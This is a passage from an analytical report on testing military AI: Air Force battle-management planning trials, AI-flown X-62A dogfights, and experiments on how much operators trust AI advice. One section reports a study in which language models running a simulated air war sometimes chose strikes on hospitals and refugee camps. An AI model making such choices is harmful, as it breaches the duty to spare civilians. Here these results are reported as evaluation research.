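DASH-2 followed in July 2025, with six companies and one military team. The tools had to pick the best available weapon system for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. According to the official account, the software was about as accurate as people.

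Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, was more reserved. At a conference that September, Claude said that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud. Claude blamed the two-week development period and expected later versions to account for such conditions.

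The two accounts are compatible. If people and software each get 70 per cent of their plans right, three human plans will include about one bad one and ten machine plans will include three. Producing 6,000 solutions to 20 problems means 300 options for each problem, of which about 90 would be bad. At one minute per option, an officer would take 100 hours to check an hour's output. In practice a staff would read only the few options that the software ranked highest, so it needs to know the error rate among those rather than the average over all options.

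According to the official account of DASH-2, a single change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. So at least two-thirds of that tool's errors had the same cause. Once somebody has found such a cause, a crew can work around it, as with engagement mode A and its low-flying helicopters.

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved from choosing weapons to building whole courses of action. A bomber, for instance, may have several possible routes to its target, each with its own risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and attacks on air defences. Seven teams, six of them from industry, worked with US, Canadian and British operators. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting navy vessel.

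Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's recommendations were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options that people produced. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. The article also describes the software as up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean about two minutes, so the two speeds may come from different tools or measurements. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that the team had seen no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

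### What lies behind 97 and 48 per cent

A score of 48 per cent is low for professionals, and Ohlund gave several reasons for it in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, put them under stress, and given them one hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Most participants knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also lacked the classified networks and performance data that they use at work.

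In DASH-3 the operators worked without their familiar equipment and much of the benefit of their training, so the 48 per cent figure is little guide to how a practised staff would do on its own network with a problem it had rehearsed. The comparison was still fair in that the software had no experience of joint operations either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The operators were often overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered details, while the best tools retained everything. Staffs in war do face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and for those conditions the result is meaningful evidence in the software's favour.

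However, the company whose software scored 97 per cent had first put all the data into a standard format, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into something the program could use. The score therefore depends on the people who prepared the inputs as well as on the program. The time of under one minute excludes their work, and a force would have to repeat at least some of it whenever the data changed.

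The 97 per cent is also the best result among several tools, and the best of several scores tends to overstate the tool's ability. Suppose that seven tools are equally good, each with a 75 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and that judges mark 30 plans from each. The scores will differ by chance, and the highest will average about 85 per cent. Chance variation of this size cannot explain the gap between 48 and 97 per cent, so the best tool was almost certainly better than the human teams at these problems unless the judges marked very few plans. But a buyer should expect it to score somewhat lower on new problems.

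Henley's article on DASH-3 gives neither the scores of the other tools nor the number of problems, and Breaking Defense reports only that at least one of the tools made fewer errors than the people did. The missing scores would help show how predictable such tools are, as well as how capable. If all seven had scored between 90 and 97 per cent, a commander could expect a similar tool from another supplier, or next year's version, to do about as well. A commander could infer almost nothing from knowing that a staff uses "an AI planning tool" if the scores had ranged from 40 to 97 per cent after the tools had read the same briefing.

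A percentage of plans also does not show how the failures are distributed. Suppose that a tool offers 300 options on each of 20 problems, as two of the DASH-2 tools did, and that 3 per cent of the 6,000 are bad. The tool would score 97 per cent however the 180 bad options were distributed. If they were spread evenly, nine to a problem, a staff that rejected one option would nearly always find that the next one worked. If they all belonged to one problem, 60 per cent of the options for that problem would fail, but a staff that knew what sort of problem it was could plan it by hand and trust the software with the other 19.

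The DASH-3 results in particular call for caution because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers introduced it by hand instead, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tests whether a plan can cope with a delay, but does not obviously test whether the software would wrongly rely on an infrared sensor to see through cloud, the kind of mistake Claude had described after DASH-2. The developers may have fixed that fault before DASH-3, but a score of 97 per cent in a trial with so little weather is weak evidence that they did.

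The Air Force itself judged which plans were "viable and tactically valid," and its article does not say who the judges were or whether they knew which plans came from software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. A plan might therefore pass as viable and still need work before anyone would carry it out. A stricter standard would lower both scores, possibly by different amounts.

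*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) shows how much can depend on a few judges. Three Brazilian fighter pilots gave marks from 1 to 5 to three language models' answers to five questions about tactics. The software drew its material from a standard manual of air combat. On the advantage of flying as a section rather than alone, two models averaged 4.67 and the third 4.00. With three judges, that is a difference of two marks in total, which two pilots each marking the third model one point lower would account for.

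DASH was supposed to test people and machines working together, but most of the published results for DASH-2 and DASH-3 describe what the software proposed, not what the operators then chose. A tool that is right 70 per cent of the time may be good enough if staff reliably reject bad plans, because it can supply another within seconds. But if staff under pressure accept the first plan they get, they will sometimes send aircraft out on a plan that cannot work, even with the best tool. For a commander, the share of bad plans that operators accepted would have been more useful than the share of the software's plans that were bad.

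Ohlund acknowledged that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the functions from the three DASH experiments in a larger experiment called MASH. Six companies and a military team built tools to identify what could be done about a target, match weapons to it and generate courses of action. Each simulation used three tools from different developers, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

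A chain of tools can be much less dependable than any single tool in it. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain will be right 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). For all 13 steps, this would fall to 67 per cent (0.97¹³). Operators can improve on these rates by checking the output between steps. Errors can also do more damage in a chain than when the tools are used separately, because a mistaken label at the start may lead later tools to produce sound plans against the wrong target.

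MASH could have measured this, but the published evidence is limited. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, estimates that the team completed five or six tasks with the tool in the time it had previously needed for one. The head of the laboratory's part in the experiment says that the volume and quality of plans rose remarkably in the second week, after developers had acted on operators' comments. That is a good sign for the tools' capability, but it also means that the operators were learning to use tools that kept changing. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that the initial trends in speed matched earlier results.

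In September 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another DASH experiment. Operators and developers could see live measurements of each run, with and without the companies' software. But *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no figures for speed or accuracy. In the same article, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those are closer to what commanders face, but judges will find it harder to agree on which answers are valid. Trials could still test whether operators can predict what the software will recommend, because judges can check a prediction even when they disagree about the recommendation.

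### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In a dogfight, two aircraft within sight of each other manoeuvre for a shot. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop software for dogfighting. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), the programme started with basic fighter manoeuvres because pilots learn these before more complicated missions.

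The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 matched programs from eight teams against each other in simulated F-16s. Some programs relied on hand-written rules and others on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and learns to favour those that earn a reward. One team's program had several learned ways of flying, each specialised for part of a fight, and another learned component that switched between them. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in a simulator, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021).

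The AI programs won by an impressive margin, but they could fly the simulated aircraft in ways that a real one should not be flown. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) notes that the programs had not yet been trained to follow the rules for combat training or safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Human pilots habitually respect such limits even in a simulator, so the score may partly reflect that the two sides followed different rules. The win showed that software could manoeuvre extremely well under the simulation's physics.

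Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added structural limits to the programs before live flights. They then installed the software in the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified to imitate other aircraft, with safety pilots aboard who could disconnect the AI. The X-62A made 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) describes two sets of programs, one for dogfights and one for combat beyond visual range. Both sets flew only against simulated opponents.

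DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulation results, which DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said were to be expected. These differences are the closest thing in these trials to a measurement of predictability, because a simulation is the developers' forecast of what the software will do in the air, and each difference is an error in that forecast. The announcement does not list the differences or give their sizes. Such a list would have shown how far a force can rely on simulation to learn how a system behaves.

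In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Over two weeks it progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Some engagements started with the AI at a disadvantage. The safety pilots switched between several AI programs to compare them and never had to take over. According to a DARPA video that Breaking Defense (2024) describes, the aircraft did not violate human norms for safe flight.

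The Air Force and DARPA declined to disclose how often the AI had won, which Hefron attributed to classification. The best-known public contest between an AI and a human pilot in real aircraft therefore provides no public evidence about which was better. Hefron said the purpose was to demonstrate that such programs could be tested safely. The flights are evidence of predictability in a limited sense, because the aircraft stayed within the bounds the testers expected. They don't show whether the testers could have predicted which way it would turn.

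*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. (Defense News counts those flights up to September 2023, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 before the dogfights.) The team sometimes revised the software within a day and could load a new version after take-off. Fast revision helps development, but it means that the flights tested a changing system. Even if an unchanged system had flown 21 times without failing, its true failure rate could still be more than one in ten. The record best supports confidence in the team and its method of testing.

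By 2025 these flights still lacked much of what makes combat unpredictable. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A had not yet combined its AI with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. The task is easier for a program that receives its opponent's exact position than for one that must estimate it from a faint, intermittent signal.

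The Air Force filled one of these gaps in April 2026, in tests described in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler). The X-62A carried a pod that detects aircraft by their heat, and an AI program used its data to steer the jet into position against a T-38 training jet (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. This is an advance on tests against simulated opponents because the program had to act on what an operational sensor detected. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. To learn how the program fails, testers would need to know what it did when the signal was poor, for instance whether it broke off, searched again or pursued something else.

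*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that the X-62A is due to get a radar next. The Air Force has also begun to move the work to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying a converted F-16 from the standard fleet, with a human on the loop. That aircraft is one of a group of converted F-16s, several of which could fly the same version of a program through the same situation. Testers could then measure how much the program's behaviour varies, which was difficult with a single X-62A whose software changed constantly.

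### The same crisis thirty times

Language models are easier to test repeatedly than aircraft, because a researcher can restart a simulated crisis as often as the budget allows. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three models this way in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each run, six imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, went through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. After each turn, another program summarised what had happened.

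Each model played 30 times from the same starting scenario, ten times in each of three regions. The main result was that LLaMA-3.1 made at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about one-third and Gemini-2.5 in about one-sixth. Such strikes breach the legal duty to distinguish between civilians and military objectives. The rates showed no clear difference between regions. They varied greatly between models, although the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 was small enough to be due to chance.

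The average number of civilian strikes per run was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. In each run, six countries could take up to three actions on each of 14 turns, or 252 in total, so civilian strikes were a very small share of the possible actions for every model. If strikes occurred independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a run would be 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number per run. The table compares this probability with the actual share of runs that had at least one strike.

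| Model | Average civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one, if strikes were independent | Runs with at least one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 97% | about 67% |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 78% | about 33% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 59% | about 17% |

Civilian strikes were clustered in certain runs. Gemini-2.5 runs that included any civilian strikes averaged about five, and the other two models had roughly the same average. The models differed mainly in how often a run included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those runs had. One likely reason for the clustering is that a strike changes the situation all six countries then respond to, so early differences between runs grow.

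When civilian strikes cluster in a few runs, a short test makes a model look safer. A staff that tried Gemini-2.5 five times on this crisis would have had a 40 per cent chance of seeing no civilian strikes at all. It might have concluded that the model avoided such targets, then seen several of these strikes in the next run. Stopping each run early would also have been misleading. The study used past attacks to estimate the civilian casualties from striking each dual-use or civilian target. The average estimate for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

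The number of strikes on dual-use targets was much steadier. All three models averaged between 14.8 and 17.4 per run, with no significant difference between them. A planner could have predicted that any of these models would attack a good deal of infrastructure, but not whether a particular run would include an attack on a hospital.

The study is limited as evidence about replacing a military staff. No people played the same crisis, and human teams in wargames also make different choices between games, so the study cannot show that the models varied more than officers would. One model controlled all six countries, so each run reflects how the model reacts to itself as well as how it would advise a single commander. The list of actions included hospitals and refugee camps as targets, which a real planning system might exclude. The casualty estimates are rough averages from a few historical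 cases, suitable for comparing models but not for predicting deaths.

The three models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their breach rates should not be applied to newer ones. But Rabanser and colleagues' repeated runs of civilian tasks, described earlier, found low consistency even in models released in mid-2026. A force that wants to use a current model for planning would have to repeat the military test on that model, using the force's own instructions and list of permitted actions. This would cost little compared with flying an aircraft, and thirty runs show the range of behaviour much better than a demonstration does.

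### Asking for forecasts

The trials provide strong evidence that AI software plans faster than people. The gain appeared in every 2025 DASH experiment and was too large for practice or poor scoring to explain. The evidence that the software plans better is weaker. It was about as accurate as people in DASH-1 and DASH-2, and its large advantage in DASH-3 came from a comparison between the best tool, using carefully prepared data, and people working outside their training. Public evidence on flying shows that software can control a fighter safely under supervision, but not that it fights better than a pilot in the air.

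Only the repeated crisis simulations measured any component of predictability. They measured how much a system's behaviour varies when the starting conditions are the same, but nobody was asked to predict what would happen. The Air Force's articles on the three DASH experiments of 2025 also report no predictions by operators, though the operators had worked beside the developers and would have been well placed to make them.

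The forecasting test proposed earlier would add little to the cost of such a trial. Suppose operators who know a planning tool read 20 new problems and mark the five on which they most expect it to fail. The tool then fails on four of the 20. If the operators were guessing, they would have marked about one of those four. Marking three or more would be good evidence of foresight, because they would mark that many by guessing only about 3 per cent of the time.

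Finding enough failures to predict would be difficult with the best DASH-3 tool. If it failed on 3 per cent of problems, 20 problems would produce fewer than one failure on average. Testers would need several hundred ordinary problems, or a smaller number chosen to be hard for the software, such as strikes in cloud with infrared weapons.

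## Experiments and surveys on how much operators trust AI

The DASH trials recorded what planning software proposed, but seldom whether people then accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one. Psychologists and political scientists study that choice by giving people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and counting how often they take it. Researchers call it automation bias when people follow wrong advice, and algorithm aversion when they keep their own judgement although the machine is more reliable. Experiments have found both errors, and the results depend heavily on whether people can check the advice themselves.

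### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right.

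Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answers in nearly half of all disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how participants' existing knowledge of AI affected their reliance on it. The estimated chance that participants would change an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Other effects were smaller. Describing the AI as well tested raised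 the chance by about two percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by three or four.

The curve shows how readily people change their answers. It counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so it is only loosely related to automation bias. Participants also got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice, even if it is bad.

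In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. Only participants whose first answer was right could be misled by wrong advice. If first answers were as accurate as during practice (77 per cent for the cadets and 52 per cent for the comparison group), the cadets gave up about 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice, and the comparison group about 35 per cent.

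The paper also reports that the two groups rejected right advice equally often, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, but these figures are doubtful. The cadets' percentage is out of 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice, right or wrong (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). The advice would have been right in about 258 of these, and the paper counts 229 of them as rejections. In most of the 229, the cadet's first answer was probably already right, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. A better measure would count only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.

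The finding about wrong advice is more robust, and it holds after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the comparison group took the survey in 2022, while the cadets took it in May 2025, after many people had learned from using chatbots that AI makes things up. The comparison group also came from nine countries. Military training may well explain some of the cadets' advantage, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, though they say they cannot prove it.

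### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants no way to check a robot's advice. They presented the task as a drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally's. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own view, and the participant could change their answer before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot disagreed at random in half the trials, and participants were never told who had been right.

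When the robot disagreed with their identifications, 135 participants in a university laboratory reversed them 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Having the robot physically present rather than projected on a screen made no detectable difference, and giving it a human form and manner had only a small effect. Random agreement also did some harm by raising participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

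Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI, noting that the robot had introduced itself as fallible and then gave random advice. But the participants had little chance of discovering that the advice was random. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would agree with a person who was right 72 per cent of the time in about eight of 12 trials, whereas the random robot agreed in six. Even the 90 per cent robot would agree six times or fewer in about one session in six. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. People who believe that a partner is more competent have good reason to defer, so the participants' mistake was to overrate the robot. In a military unit, operators get such beliefs from test reports, instructors and suppliers.

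### Soldiers who held back

An Australian experiment also used worthless advice, with the opposite result. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 54 trainee officers in August 2024 and another 27 in September. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, deciding whether to shoot a stranger who produced a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had a correct label of the kind that recognition software generates, some had a wrong label, and some had none.

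In the first round, trainees made the correct decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 75.9 per cent with wrong labels and 78.2 per cent with no label. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for the second round. Trainees were then right 69.4 per cent of the time with correct labels, 72.2 per cent with wrong labels and 66.7 per cent with no label. None of the differences between labels was statistically significant.

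However, the first round produced only 648 decisions, about 216 for each kind of label, so the 2.7-point advantage of correct over wrong labels has a margin of error of about eight points. Correct labels could have helped by as much as ten points without the researchers detecting it. The labels were also wrong about as often as they were right, so trainees lost nothing by ignoring them.

People who could see the object ignored random advice, while those who had to rely on a fading memory followed it. Of the military jobs described earlier, steering a boat in daylight resembles the Australian task, because a supervisor with a camera can see the buoy that the software has misread. An air-defence operator is closer to Holbrook's participants, because a radar track shows no wings or markings and the operator may never learn whether the label was right.

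The largest experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

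This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they trust machines too little. A soldier who refuses to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may be right, whoever recommended it, and the greater willingness to believe human officers could itself be the error. Telling which group decided better would require knowing how often each source was right.

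### What each error costs

When a military AI system is accurate, operators can do more damage by rejecting its correct advice than by approving its wrong advice, because much more of its advice is correct. Public debate concentrates on operators who approve whatever the system suggests.

In the earlier example, engagement mode B labels 980 of 1,000 tracks correctly and makes 20 scattered errors. If its operator follows one in five of the wrong labels and rejects one in 20 of the right ones, the operator lets through four of the machine's errors but adds 49 new ones. That makes 53 errors, compared with 20 for the machine alone. An operator who still followed one in five wrong labels would improve on the machine only by rejecting fewer than 16 of the 980 right ones, or about one in 60.

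Commanders would not weigh all these errors equally. An operator who wrongly overrules a "hostile" label lets an attacker through, while one who wrongly accepts it may shoot down an airliner. In peacetime, with airliners overhead, a commander might accept 49 needless refusals to prevent 16 mistaken attacks. During a missile raid, the same refusals could lead to the loss of a base. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on the situation, and an operator who has learned one level in exercises may apply it in a situation that calls for another. An operator using mode A avoids most of this trade-off by doubting only the labels on low-flying helicopters.

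### Experience and the first mistake

Experience with a reliable machine tends to increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. That fits Bainbridge's argument about operators who get little practice. Relying more on an accurate machine is also reasonable up to a point, since checking one that is nearly always right takes time the operator could spend on something else. General knowledge of AI is a different kind of experience, and in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who had a lot of it changed their answers least.

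People who work with a faulty AI can also learn to make its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped. In one experiment, the errors did not decline at all and spread to ambiguous images. The researchers suggest that participants had learned from the AI's output a new rule for sorting the images. If the same happens in an operations room, a crew will keep making a faulty classifier's errors for some time after the armed force withdraws it.

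Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. When the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers changed them again.

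The robot and the human look equally persuasive, although with groups of this size the true difference could be 25 points in either direction. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group of cadets who had just met their assistant, so the experiment cannot show what the three months contributed. The dilemma also had no right answer against which to score the advice. The experiment does show that, even after long collaboration, one recommendation can move a person's judgement and the next can then move it in the opposite direction.

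Users often start rejecting good advice after they notice a mistake. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the software's labels after seeing it mislabel something. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did not test whether the trainees' decisions changed after that first mistake. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a failure increased distrust even of a normally very reliable system.

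A simple model shows why the timing of a failure matters. Suppose a user who knows nothing about a system estimates its chance of being right as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of right outputs among the n seen so far. This estimate, known as Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50 per cent. If the first output is wrong, it falls to 33 per cent, and the system then needs 17 right outputs in a row to bring it to 90 per cent. If the mistake comes after the 17 right outputs instead, the estimate still ends at 90 per cent but never drops below 50.

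The order in which good and bad labels appear doesn't change the final estimate of a user who keeps watching, but it matters because people who distrust a system stop using it. Excessive distrust is harder to correct than excessive trust, because a crew that switches off a classifier after one bad label never sees the 17 good ones. A crew that trusts it too much will eventually see it fail, if somebody tells them how each case turned out. A force can avoid this problem by leaving the software running in the background and regularly showing crews its record.

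An operator's expectations probably also affect how much trust they lose after a mistake. One mistake will lower trust a lot if the operator has heard that the machine is almost never wrong, but very little if they have heard that it mislabels two tracks in 100, and which kind.

### Displaying confidence and reasons

Designers hope to improve calibration by showing operators how sure a system is or why it reached its answer. In the aircraft experiments the signal of confidence was the description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. The young civilians whom Kahn and colleagues used for comparison hardly reacted to it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, and they made no significant distinction between AI and human advisers. (The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate for cadets, 14 per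 cent, so the ratio is a safer guide than the percentages.)

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did use the information, and officers should pay more attention to test results than to whether an adviser is a machine. But the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, and cadets gained nothing by relying on it more. The result shows that future officers will respond to a claim about testing, which helps them if the claim is true but leads them to trust a system too much if its supplier has exaggerated.

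An operator also can't use a general description of testing to judge whether the system is right about the track now on the screen. To judge that, the operator needs a confidence figure that is lower when the system is about to be wrong. In the civilian tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, some of the newest language models were poor at giving such figures. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend experiments that display confidence figures from a system that is right about 80 per cent of the time. With mode B, a figure that picked out the 20 errors would give operators a short list of cases to check by hand, which they already have with mode A.

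In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information about a recommendation closed the gap in acceptance between strikes proposed by software and those proposed by human officers. *Black Box Warfare* adds that explanatory features promoted more thoughtful evaluation. These results are encouraging, but higher acceptance is an improvement only if the additional recommendations accepted are good. An explanation that made every strike look more convincing would also close the gap. A decisive test would mix bad recommendations with good ones and measure whether explanations helped soldiers reject the bad ones. Citing a 2025 review, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

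Other designs try to make the operator think before the machine gives its advice. Holbrook and colleagues mention an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust, and suggest requiring a period of deliberation or giving advice only on request. But their own participants had already answered before the robot responded, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. Making people answer first may not be enough when they have no further evidence to consult. Answering first also takes time that a missile crew may not have, although a planning staff usually does.

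### What officers and crews say

Surveys and interviews can reach people who are hard to bring into a laboratory. In *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed US ground controllers, who call in and direct air strikes. The controllers preferred crewed to uncrewed aircraft, particularly when friendly troops were close to the enemy. Human pilots flew the uncrewed aircraft of that time from distant ground stations, so this preference was not about AI. It does show that people whose lives depend on an aircraft care about where its crew is as well as what the aircraft can do. An aircraft without any pilot may face at least as much reluctance.

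Future officers seem both enthusiastic about AI and wary of it. Kahn and colleagues asked the cadets and their civilian comparison group how far they agreed with various statements. The share who agreed that AI is exciting exceeded the share who disagreed by 79.5 percentage points among cadets and 61.6 among civilians. When asked whether AI is more accurate than people, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which US military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how forces should use and oversee it.

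Questionnaire answers about trust in AI are an unreliable guide to behaviour. On a combined scale of trust in AI from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the comparison group 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group. Within the two groups, people's attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The questionnaire would therefore have been little help to a commander deciding which of them needed closer supervision.

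The Australian trainees misjudged their own decisions. With blurred clips, they reported in 45.2 per cent of cases that a wrong label had made their decision worse. Yet they decided correctly slightly more often with wrong labels than with right ones or none. They also remained confident when their decisions were wrong, and were more confident with blurred clips than with clear ones. Asking operators after an exercise whether the software helped them is easy, but it cannot replace comparing their decisions with and without it.

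In statements in 2026, senior figures mostly treated trust as something to increase. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to boosting trust between operators and Collaborative Combat Aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Earlier that month, he had compared machines with human operators and said "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Tucker (2026) wrote in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators were comfortable with AI agents.

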